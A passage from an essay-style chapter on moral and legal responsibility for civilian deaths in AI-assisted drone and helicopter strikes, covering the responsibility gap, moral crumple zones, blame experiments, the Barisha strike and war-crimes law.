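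A Reaper crew sent to the same target would have had a live picture. The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m., and a crew that watched the building beforehand might have noticed children, or at least the separate entrance and the wall between the school and the base. But the crew would have needed time to watch, and they would have had to check the target record rather than assume it was correct.

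Such speed was common in the war. The US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

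A force can match its reliance on AI to the system's performance only if it learns from failures. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that after a strike gravely harms civilians, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and publicly account for what happened. An internal review can still correct a faulty database, but it will help a crew decide how far to trust the next target only if the crew receives the findings.

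## Moral responsibility and how it divides between crew and others

A crew that never hears about a system's past failures may trust it too much and kill someone as a result. Whether the crew deserves blame is a separate question from whether a court could convict them. Moral responsibility for an outcome means deserving praise or blame for it, and philosophers usually hold that this requires control over what happened and knowledge of the relevant facts.

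The word "responsible" has other meanings that are easily confused. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on civilian harm by teams of people and AI, takes five from the Edinburgh Declaration, a statement on responsible AI. Causal responsibility is about what made an event happen, moral responsibility is about who must answer for it, legal responsibility is about who is liable, role responsibility is about whose job it was to act, and virtue responsibility is about how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Software that labels a person carrying a shovel "armed" can be causally responsible for a death without being morally responsible for it. A sensor operator whose job is to check the label has a role responsibility even if nobody fires.

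### Control and knowledge

Devitt follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people deserve blame for a harm if their action caused it or contributed significantly to it, and they were at fault in acting that way. They can be at fault without intending harm, through recklessness (foreseeing the harm and doing nothing to prevent it) or negligence (never considering the likely consequences). Devitt adds that they must also have understood their situation, been able to intervene and been free to make the decision.

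Suppose the crew watching the pickup launches a strike, and the three people turn out to be farm workers with tools. Several people had some control over the strike and some knowledge of the facts.

| Person | What they could have changed | What they knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Could object, zoom in or steer the missile away | Whether one of the shapes looked like a shovel |
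| Pilot | Could refuse to release the missile | What the operator had seen and how much time was left |
| Ground commander | Could withhold approval or ask for a longer look | The danger to the troops, but only reports about the pickup |
| Staff who fielded the software | Could restrict its use at night or send test results with each label | How often the label was wrong in tests |
| Developers | Could change the training footage, the threshold or the display | Which objects the network confused, but nothing about this pickup |

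The crew has the most control in the last ninety seconds but knows little about the software. The staff and developers know more about it but cannot see the pickup. Each is still responsible for how they used the control and knowledge they had.

Control comes in degrees, and a pilot with ninety seconds to decide has more of it than a pilot with four seconds. A pilot whose refusal would only send the target to another crew has little control over whether the people targeted die, but complete control over whether to kill them personally. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a poor excuse for firing, though it is a good reason to ask why the force ignored the first crew's objection.

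### When ignorance excuses

Devitt accepts that people misinformed by others do not deserve blame, unless they kept themselves uninformed. To apply this to the pickup, an investigator has to examine the moments before the crew fired when they could have learned more.

Suppose the crew uses the whole ninety seconds. The sensor operator tries both cameras, and the pilot asks for a second source. A scout near the road honestly but mistakenly reports rifles. The crew fires at three farm workers, but they did everything anyone could fairly ask in the time, so their ignorance excuses them.

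Now suppose the crew accepts the label after twenty seconds and spends the other seventy waiting for clearance. Switching cameras would have taken ten seconds and shown the blade of a shovel. The crew still doesn't know about the shovel, but it is negligent because nobody looked. If the operator had thought one shape looked odd and decided not to check, that would be recklessness.

If the other camera would have shown the same blurred shapes, checking it would have made no difference. The crew was still careless, but their carelessness did not contribute to the deaths. By Feinberg's test, they deserve blame for taking the risk but not for the killing. Many people find this uncomfortable, because only luck separates this crew from an equally careless one whose check would have prevented the deaths. A squadron that wants to prevent the next mistake has reason to treat both crews alike.

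Blameworthy ignorance can begin long before the mission. Suppose a test report shows that the software often mistakes long tools for rifles at night. If headquarters never passed the report on, the crew has an excuse but headquarters does not. If the warning was in last week's briefing and the pilot skipped it, the pilot is still responsible for not knowing, even though he or she cannot correct that in ninety seconds.

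Responsibility also depends on whether the crew actually had time to make the required checks. A crew handling three aircraft and a queue of alerts more than two minutes long does not have time to view every target from two camera angles, even if a rule requires it. If they skip the second angle under that workload, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. The crew's share grows if they never report that they can't keep up.

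Devitt sees a further danger in language models that explain their recommendations fluently. An explanation can give true reasons for a strike and still mislead by leaving out the doubtful ones, and people find advice more persuasive when it is easy to take in. An operator could then feel well informed without being so. Blame depends on whether the operator had the facts that mattered, or could have got them by asking.

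### The responsibility gap

British policy forbids any "responsibility gap" between commanders and AI systems. The phrase comes from a philosophical argument that such gaps are unavoidable with some machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people divide blame for ordinary devices. The user is responsible if a candle used in the normal way burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The operating manual marks the boundary, because users learn from it what the device will do and can therefore control it.

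Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The user did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted this failure.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

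1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines learn or decide in ways that their makers and users cannot predict or control in the particular case.
3. For some of the harm these machines do, therefore, no maker or user deserves blame.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either.
5. In those cases nobody does, and this is the responsibility gap.
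6. A just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, above all for the deaths of civilians.
7. It is therefore wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody to answer.

Matthias makes most of the argument that there is a responsibility gap, and Sparrow adds the moral conclusion about war. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon to blaming parents for what their grown children do, and argues that the officer who orders its use cannot justly be blamed either. He rules out blaming the machine because blame goes with punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

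Sparrow defends the sixth step mainly by appeal to respect. He argues that to kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons for which this is the normal result.

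Neither Sparrow's nor Matthias's argument applies directly to a Reaper crew. Sparrow grants that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for now, though he expects military pressure for speed to remove the human eventually. Matthias considers having an expert verify each output but dismisses this for machines built to work where no expert is available, whereas an RPA ground station has two trained people in it.

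But a pilot can approve a strike with very little control or knowledge, so the responsibility gap could reopen even with a human in the loop.

### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers object to treating the machine as a decision-maker. According to *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, a system may pursue a goal people have given it, but responsibility stays with "those who delegate and design". Hurley holds for the same reason that only humans bear responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, arguing that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

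Sparrow's machine looks odd because it must decide enough for itself that its commander is not to blame, but not so much that it can be blamed itself. Sparrow accepts that even very advanced machines would probably fall into this grey area, and thinks that is exactly the problem. Whoever is right about such machines, software that draws a box round a truck is a tool, far from the grey area.

If the AI is a tool, an investigator has reason to look for a human at fault, but there may not be one. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover down a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. The rover is a tool, nobody was careless, and society bears the loss. Some strikes with AI may likewise be accidents in which everyone took proper care. But a force can't claim this very often, because after several similar accidents it knows about the problem.

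A commander does not need to predict a particular error to be responsible for it. Artillery officers don't know where each shell will land, but they know how widely the shells scatter, and they choose to fire. If tests show that a detector is wrong 13 times in 100, a commander who uses it accepts that risk. This argument works best for networks that developers train and then freeze, because testers can measure the error rate in advance. It works less well for Matthias's lift, which keeps changing. Still, a commander who sends untested software into new terrain knows that the risk is unknown, and going ahead without good reason looks like recklessness.

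Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would meet Sparrow's demand that someone answer to the relatives, which is valuable, but it would not make that person deserve blame, because signing a document does not give anyone control or foresight. If a general accepts responsibility for a system and tests it thoroughly, and it then fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, the general owes an explanation and perhaps a resignation, but is hardly guilty of the deaths.

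Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already solves Sparrow's problem because it distributes responsibility among people with different powers. One worry is that when ten people share the blame, each person's share becomes too small to matter. Devitt cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed this "problem of many hands" among the ways computers obscure accountability.

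Blame does not have to be divided into shares, though. Suppose an analyst, a sensor operator and a ground commander could each have caught a mislabelled shovel four times in five. If all three had checked independently, only about 1 such error in 125 would have got through. But each assumed the others were checking, so nobody did. None of them can claim that their own check was unnecessary, because it would have stopped the strike four times in five even with the other two skipping theirs. Each is therefore fully responsible for failing to check.

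Other writers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think they matter less. If AI cut mistaken killings from ten to five and left nobody to blame for the five, banning it would mean five more mistaken killings. Sparrow would presumably reply that respect for the dead does not depend on the number of deaths. The disagreement is about whether blame has value beyond the deaths it prevents, which testing the technology cannot settle.

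For AI decision support, the replies seem stronger than the argument. People choose to field the software, set its threshold and approve the strike, so somebody usually had enough control to answer for what went wrong, though it is often harder to find out who. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, from a public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation for an official decision. An air force can create a public accountability gap just by classifying its records.

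### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish worries that people will find someone to blame too easily. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the system and the people who built it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her worry is compatible with Matthias's, because when nobody deserves the full blame, an institution might look for someone to take it.

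Devitt's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a highway. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a bicycle at 2.6 seconds before impact back to "other" at 1.5 seconds. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the test driver, who had been on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. By Devitt's account, the legal blame fell on the driver alone.

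Uber contributed heavily to the driver's inattention. A year earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, so the driver no longer had a second person to watch the road or talk to. It had also turned down the safety settings because frequent alerts were distracting drivers. The car made few mistakes by then, so a driver alone for hundreds of miles had little reason to keep watching. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, as researchers have known since the Second World War, when British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched.

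The driver was still at fault because, as Devitt acknowledges, someone watching the road could have seen Herzberg and stopped the car. But it seems unfair that the driver bore all of the blame. The same reasoning would apply to a sensor operator who approves a wrong label after fifty correct ones, in a ground station where someone has removed the third crew member and multiplied the alerts. Investigators would be right to ask why the operator didn't check the label, but they should put the same effort into asking who designed a job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

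Devitt calls people in this position "cooked apples". The phrase plays on the habit of blaming atrocities on a few bad apples, soldiers who kill civilians on purpose, or "mad apples", who have lost their judgment in war. Cooked apples are decent people in a system that leaves them little chance to act well. They may have had too little time to decide, had the wrong information, or learned from long experience that the system did not need them to intervene.

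The idea builds on the work of the political scientist Neta Crawford, who divides unintended civilian harm into genuine accidents, systemic harm that results from an organisation's rules and training, and foreseeable harm that commanders accept as militarily necessary. Crawford argues that armed forces often classify systemic harm as accidental. A detector that mislabels herders in one valley every week causes systemic harm, even if each strike looks like an accident to the crew that carried it out.

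Blaming a system in this way assumes that an organisation can bear moral responsibility. Some philosophers deny this because an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Devitt follows Crawford in assuming that it can bear responsibility, and does not try to prove it. Much of the argument holds without this premise, because individuals write the rules, cut the posts and sign off the software, and they can feel guilt.

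Devitt's military example is the American gunship attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The US military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, including the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the technical and human systems behind the attack, and that the charity never learned who was ultimately responsible. But a general was among the twelve, so the case is a better example of a lack of explanation than of blame stopping at the lowest rank.

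Record-keeping could expose crews to more blame. Devitt examines Palantir's publicity for a language-model platform. The publicity promises a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do, but gives no clear guidance on how an operator could verify the model's output. Such a record helps investigators, but it shows most clearly who pressed which button. A fair log would also have to show what evidence was on the screen, how long the operator had, and what the force knew about the software's errors.

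### How responsible operators feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. They asked 274 people, recruited online, to oversee an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Participants watched a video of each emergency that stopped shortly after the emergency began. They then had up to seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

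Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those in any other group. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Participants with two options felt more responsible, but having four or six did not measurably increase the feeling further. The single-option group made better decisions because the AI had removed the wrong options. They felt less responsible but did not rate the developer as more responsible, so some of the responsibility went unassigned.

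In theory, the single-option group could still refuse, but people in all groups rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice. A crew deciding whether to fire usually has a more meaningful choice, because if it refuses, its missile kills no one. Its choice is more like the one in the study when troops are under attack and waiting also leads to deaths.

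Soldiers took part in a series of experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes the original task, in which 31 cadets played drone operators looking at a grid of 2,500 cells. One white cell might show an enemy, and a hundred grey cells each stood for ten allied soldiers. If a cadet left an enemy alone, five allies died, but attacking could kill allies who were too close. The cadets worked without help, with processed information, or with a recommendation.

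The researchers measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing events through one's own actions, by asking how responsible they felt and by having them estimate the time between pressing a key and seeing the result. People tend to perceive that interval as shorter when they have acted voluntarily. A cadet who wants to sound responsible can't easily fake the time estimate.

A later experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets either an aggressive AI or a cautious one. Both AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without help. However, their sense of agency, measured indirectly, rose in the difficult cases. How responsible people say they feel may therefore not match how strongly they experience an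 action as their own.

The reported drop in felt responsibility is modest. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers to decide on simulated attacks within either 15 or 4 seconds. On a scale from −100 to 100, felt responsibility averaged 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It averaged 73.3 with the longer deadline and 70.8 with the shorter. Participants still felt largely responsible, and a six-point difference on a 200-point scale might not change how anyone behaves.

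In *Split-Second Decisions*, a follow-up in which some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong, cadets and officers made more bad choices with the advice than without it. They did not follow it more when the deadline was tighter, which is some evidence that time pressure alone does not cause overreliance. But Salatino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with unmanned vehicles in which people caught fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Participants in the follow-up also took back some of the responsibility when the AI was wrong, perhaps because an obvious error reminded them that the decision was theirs.

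These ratings measure only how responsible participants felt. The Belgian participants who had AI advice could ignore it, and they had the same button and scenario as before. They had no less control, so feeling less responsible was a mistake. Faas's single-option group did have less control, so their feeling was more accurate.

Crews can also feel more responsible than they are. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could keep operators feeling responsible by offering choices that make no difference. For instance, a ground station might let the crew choose between two missiles but not refuse the target. The crew would feel responsible for a killing that someone else had decided on, which could contribute to moral injury.

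Devitt suggests finding such mismatches before a system enters service. Researchers would take operators through a past or simulated decision and ask when they felt responsible, free to use their own judgment and capable of deciding. The answers would then need checking against the facts. If operators say they felt free to refuse when the software had already passed the target to another crew, either the software or the training needs to change.

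### Whom other people blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) presented Sparrow's story to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human called Woods in half of the versions and EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions", in the others. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and of the general from 1 to 7.

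People in all three countries judged the act about equally wrong whether a human or an AI was flying. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, Woods, with the largest difference in Germany, but they did not find blaming it absurd. The AI's average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and around the middle in Japan. They blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending Woods, but still less than they blamed Woods. The average for pilot and general together was almost the same whether the AI or Woods flew.

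Sparrow had expected people to be reluctant to blame a machine. These participants instead seem to have kept the total amount of blame roughly constant, moving some of it to the commander and the rest to the AI. Blaming the AI is a problem on almost any philosophical view, because it does not hold the people who built or used the system accountable. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work prompted the experiment, fears that companies and officials could exploit this habit to escape blame.

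These results do not show a moral crumple zone, but the scenario was not suited to finding one. It involved a deliberate war crime, and the AI version had no operator between the general and the machine. In an experiment closer to the pickup case, a crew would approve a wrong label, and researchers would vary how much time and information the crew had. If participants blamed a crew that had four seconds to decide as much as one that had ten minutes, that would support Elish's worry.

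*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises another experiment, in which participants read about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. They blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. If superiors react the same way, a crew may expect more trouble for suspending a doubtful attack than for going through with it.

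Wording also affects blame. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe research by Petersen and Almor, who told some people that "Dr. AI advised" a harmful course and others that someone had used an AI system to advise it. The wording changed how people assigned responsibility, mostly among those with little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues warn that describing software as an agent may draw blame away from developers and organisations. To be fair, investigators would do well to write "the staff used software that labelled the truck" rather than "the AI identified the truck".

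### The strike near Barisha

The helicopter attack during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, on 26 October 2019 involved most of these people. A ground commander called in the attack after Maven's software detected a van. Shabibi reports that most of the American surveillance was directed at al-Baghdadi's compound, which may be why human watchers had missed the van. The attack killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. Airwars lists up to nine civilians reportedly killed in the whole raid.

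Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. A reviewer for Lawfare found it hard to see how Manson had learned so much about the project. The other details come from a confidential Pentagon report of June 2020, which NPR obtained through a lawsuit. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the last minute in detail but does not mention Maven.

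At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where American forces had just been fighting. It turned toward the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The van kept going and the aircraft struck it. When the men fled, American forces fired at them again.

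The Pentagon maintains that the men were enemy combatants who ignored the warning. If so, the strike may have wronged nobody. But NPR found no evidence for this beyond the troops' assessment that night. Officials dropped an early claim that the van had fired on the helicopters. A pilot took explosions after the strike as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon later could not establish what had exploded. The report's analyst recommended a secret annex on why the men counted as combatants, and Central Command found no record that anyone had written it. The rest of this section divides blame on the assumption that the three were farm workers on their way home, as Barakat says.

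**The developers** supplied software that correctly detected a van. The attack might not have happened without that detection, so their work was part of the cause, but no public evidence shows that they were at fault. They would deserve some blame if the display had presented an unidentified vehicle as hostile, or if they had encouraged the military to think that the software could tell fighters from labourers. Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" overstates the software's role.

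The people who planned the raid and fielded Maven bore more responsibility. They introduced a tool that found vehicles faster than anyone could identify the people inside, so they needed a procedure for what to do after it found one. Finding the van early at Barisha could have protected the men by allowing time for a clearer warning. Devitt cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses that recommends using AI to alert forces to civilians passing near a target, because forces concentrating on the target often miss them. Larry Lewis of the same center, who has advised the US military on reducing civilian casualties, told NPR that using lethal force as a signal to stop causes misunderstandings that lead to escalation. He saw the strike as one of many such misidentifications, which puts it closer to Crawford's systemic harm than to an accident.

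**The ground commander** probably bears the largest individual share, because he or she had the authority to attack or wait. There was real reason to fear the van, which was coming from the direction of a firefight at night and might have carried a bomb. If the troops were 344 metres from the turn, the van still had about 180 metres to go when the warning shots came, which left 27 seconds at NPR's assumed speed. Waiting the full 27 seconds would have been reckless toward the troops, but waiting another five or ten might have shown whether the driver was braking. How far the commander is to blame depends on what the crews and analysts had reported about the van and the warning, which is not public.

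**The helicopter crews** had the weapons and perhaps the best view. Whichever crew fired the warning shots could see how close to the van they landed. A van that keeps rolling for three seconds after shots in the dark has shown almost no sign of hostile intent, and the crew could have told the commander so. The commander's order reduces the crews' blame for the first attack, because they could reasonably assume that the commander knew more about the threat. It reduces their blame less for firing on the men as they ran, because by then the van had stopped and the danger that had justified the hurry was largely over.

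The software therefore leaves no culpability gap at Barisha, because people made each of the important decisions, even though outsiders cannot name most of them. The families and Barakat lack an explanation. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the Pentagon's analysis dealt with whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, but did not properly address whether they had killed civilians by mistake. The troops could have acted reasonably and still killed civilians by mistake.

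The people who handled the case afterwards are responsible for that failure, though not for the deaths. They doubted Barakat's account but apparently never contacted him. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation and, according to Shabibi, never released the results. In 2023 Barakat could not work and could no longer afford physical therapy, which cost about $8 a session. The Pentagon could have paid for his therapy without deciding who was to blame.

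## Legal liability when a strike goes wrong

Legal liability exists where a court or another authority can punish someone or make them pay, so it does not cover voluntary payments to victims. After a wrongful strike, a crew member may have committed a crime, and a commander may have ordered that crime or failed to prevent it. The state may owe compensation for breaking international law, and the software's maker may owe damages for a faulty product. Each kind of liability has its own test, so a state can be liable for a strike in which nobody committed a crime.

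### The state of mind for a war crime

As Cox observes in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), the basic facts of a strike that kills civilians are often not in dispute. Whether the strike was a war crime or an accident usually depends on mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, one of the most serious war crimes, to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury, but the protocol does not define "wilfully".

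Suppose the sensor operator watching the pickup notices that one man's rifle looks like a shovel. If the operator is sure the man is a farmer and helps to kill him anyway, the attack is intentional. If the operator thinks he may well be a farmer and accepts the risk, the attack is reckless, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime. If it never occurs to the operator that the label could be wrong, the operator is at most negligent, and ordinary negligence is not enough.

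The ICRC's commentary on the protocol counts recklessness as wilful, and describes a reckless attacker as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this definition in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and its appeals judges agreed.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a stricter test. Under Article 30, the accused must have acted with both intent and knowledge unless the treaty provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it might occur is not enough. The negotiators dropped a definition of recklessness that had appeared in an early draft. It covered people who knew they were taking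 a highly unreasonable risk and did not care about the result. One early ICC decision suggested that accepting a risk might suffice, but later decisions rejected that reading.

Cox, the former military lawyer who objected to the Pentagon's presumption of civilian status, thinks the judges in Galić's case were wrong to take their definition from the ICRC without examining it. The ICRC had relied partly on its own commentary about detainees. A guard has a prisoner under control and normally has no reason to use force, whereas a crew in combat has to use force based on uncertain information. Cox also points out that the defendants in these cases at least knew they were attacking civilians, so the recklessness test did not decide the verdicts.

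That last point is strong, because a test that has never decided a case is weak evidence of settled law. The contrast with detainees is less persuasive. The rule on doubt already requires crews to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt, so a recklessness standard would punish crews only if they ignored their doubts.

Britain has joined the International Criminal Court, which can try a British crew if Britain is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. The United States has not joined, so an American crew would most likely face a court-martial, if it faced any court.

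Criminal law almost always defines attack crimes by conduct rather than result, as Corn notes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (2024). Civilian deaths alone therefore do not prove a crime. Under the Rome Statute, a crew that fires at people it knows to be civilians commits a crime even if the missile misses. Prosecutors often have to infer intent from the circumstances. According to case law collected by the Case Matrix Network, an apparently disproportionate attack can sometimes support the inference that civilians were the real target.

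### Lesser offences and honest mistakes

Military law also punishes conduct far less serious than a war crime. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US armed forces' criminal code, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or regulation or to be derelict in one's duties. Dereliction can be negligent, so a prosecutor would need to show only that the sensor operator had a duty to check and carelessly failed to do it, even if the operator suspected nothing. The Air Force's rule that crews must positively identify a target before releasing a weapon imposes such a duty. A careless killing can in principle also be involuntary manslaughter if the negligence is serious enough.

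A crew accused of attacking civilians would probably plead mistake of fact, meaning that they held a false belief that would have made their act lawful if true. A pilot who fires at a truck honestly believing it is a tank has not intended to attack civilians. Under Article 30, even a foolish belief can rule out intent if the pilot really held it. Such a belief is no defense to a charge of negligent dereliction, which depends on whether a careful crew would have made the same mistake.

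The defence covers mistakes of fact, not mistakes of law, which are rarely an excuse. If the crew took the label "armed" to mean that the three people were insurgents, they made a mistake of fact. If they realised the three might be farmers with rifles but thought anyone with a rifle was a lawful target, their mistake was one of law.

### Orders and refusals

A crew may also argue that it was following orders. Under US court-martial rules, this is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* traces this principle through several trials. Lieutenant William Calley used the defence when he was tried for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, but the court rejected it because it regarded a soldier as "a reasoning agent", not an automaton. At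 the 1945 trial of German submariners who had killed shipwrecked sailors, the British judge advocate accepted that no sailor carries "a library of international law", but thought this order was obviously unlawful.

The duty to refuse illegal orders is similarly limited. US troops must refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example. They do not have to examine every order for doubtful points of law.

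If an order is unlawful but not clearly so, a crew has a defence whether it obeys or refuses. The defence for refusing is that US military law punishes disobedience only of lawful orders, but the crew may have to show at its own trial that the order was unlawful. *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say* (Philipps, 2025) quotes Brenner Fissell, a law professor who helps run the Orders Project, which connects troops with independent lawyers. Fissell said that someone who refuses could lose their job and go to jail before a judge agreed with them, which creates a "huge incentive to just obey". The commanders who gave the order would also lead the prosecution, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*.

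Some drone crews have faced this problem since September 2025, when the United States began missile strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. The Trump administration calls the strikes lawful acts of war, but many legal experts call them murder. By December at least one drone pilot had called the Orders Project, although most callers worked in planning, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes* (2025). The Detroit News's *U.S. boat strikes killed over 200 people* found no record of anyone refusing to take part.

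The Justice Department reportedly wrote a classified memo arguing that the troops would not be in legal jeopardy, according to the public broadcaster TPT. Such a memo could support a pilot's claim that they did not know an order was unlawful, but it would not bind a court. It would be of little help if the order was to kill survivors in the water.

### Whether an AI recommendation can be an order

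Legally, only a person with the proper authority can give an order, so a recommendation from software is not an order. A crew can therefore reject the recommendation without disobeying anyone, but cannot plead superior orders if they follow it and it turns out to be bad.

A crew in a ground station may have no way of telling whether an analyst or a program produced a target's name. Crews often receive their targets, with little discussion, from "the customer", their term for whichever command asked for the mission. Bennet Miller, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, told Philipps that his team once followed an Afghan man whom the customer had identified as a Taliban financier. They watched him play with his children, and then the customer gave the order to kill him. A week later the same name was back on the strike list, and Miller realised that they had killed the wrong man.

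Legal liability depends on whether a person with authority has adopted the recommendation, and in what form. If the ground commander reads the label "armed" and clears the crew to fire, the crew is permitted but not obliged to shoot. Having been cleared to fire is therefore a weaker defence than having been ordered to.

A commander could also issue a standing order to attack anyone the software labels "armed" with a score above 0.85, unless the crew can show that the person is a civilian. This would be a real order, and the commander would be responsible for it. It would be unlawful because it reverses the rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, but a new pilot might not see this as readily as with an order to shoot shipwrecked sailors.

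### Commanders, states and manufacturers

A commander who decides on an unlawful attack can be guilty in the same way as the crew. The Yugoslav tribunal held that commanders can also be liable for crimes their troops commit in carrying out an order, if they gave it while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that this would happen. Command responsibility also covers superiors who gave no order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

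The "should have known" standard for commanders is lower than the one Article 30 sets for the pilot. But command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and an honest crew that trusts a wrong label has not committed one. The software cannot count as the subordinate, because a commander cannot put a program on trial. The commander's liability therefore does little for an honest mistake that began with software, although *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) notes that many people see it as a cure for accountability gaps.

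The state can be liable even if no individual had a guilty mind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. If staff fielded a detector without testing it at night, the state may have failed to take feasible precautions, even if nobody foresaw the deaths. The state has no duty to pay when a strike kills civilians despite every feasible precaution. Liability is hard to enforce because victims usually cannot bring a claim themselves, and American law bars most lawsuits over combat. Armed forces more often make condolence payments, which are voluntary and admit no fault.

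The manufacturer could face a civil claim over defective software, but US law protects military contractors well. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court barred design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer had warned of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. Claims arising from combat are even harder to win. After the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a federal appeals court dismissed claims against both the government and the companies that made the ship's Aegis combat system.

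In theory, programmers could be criminally liable, as could the officials who carry out the legal review that Article 36 of the protocol requires for new weapons. Bo treats the conditions for both as open questions. A programmer who sets a threshold knows that the software will make mistakes, but not when or about whom, and knowing this is very different from intending to attack civilians.

### Four strikes on the pickup

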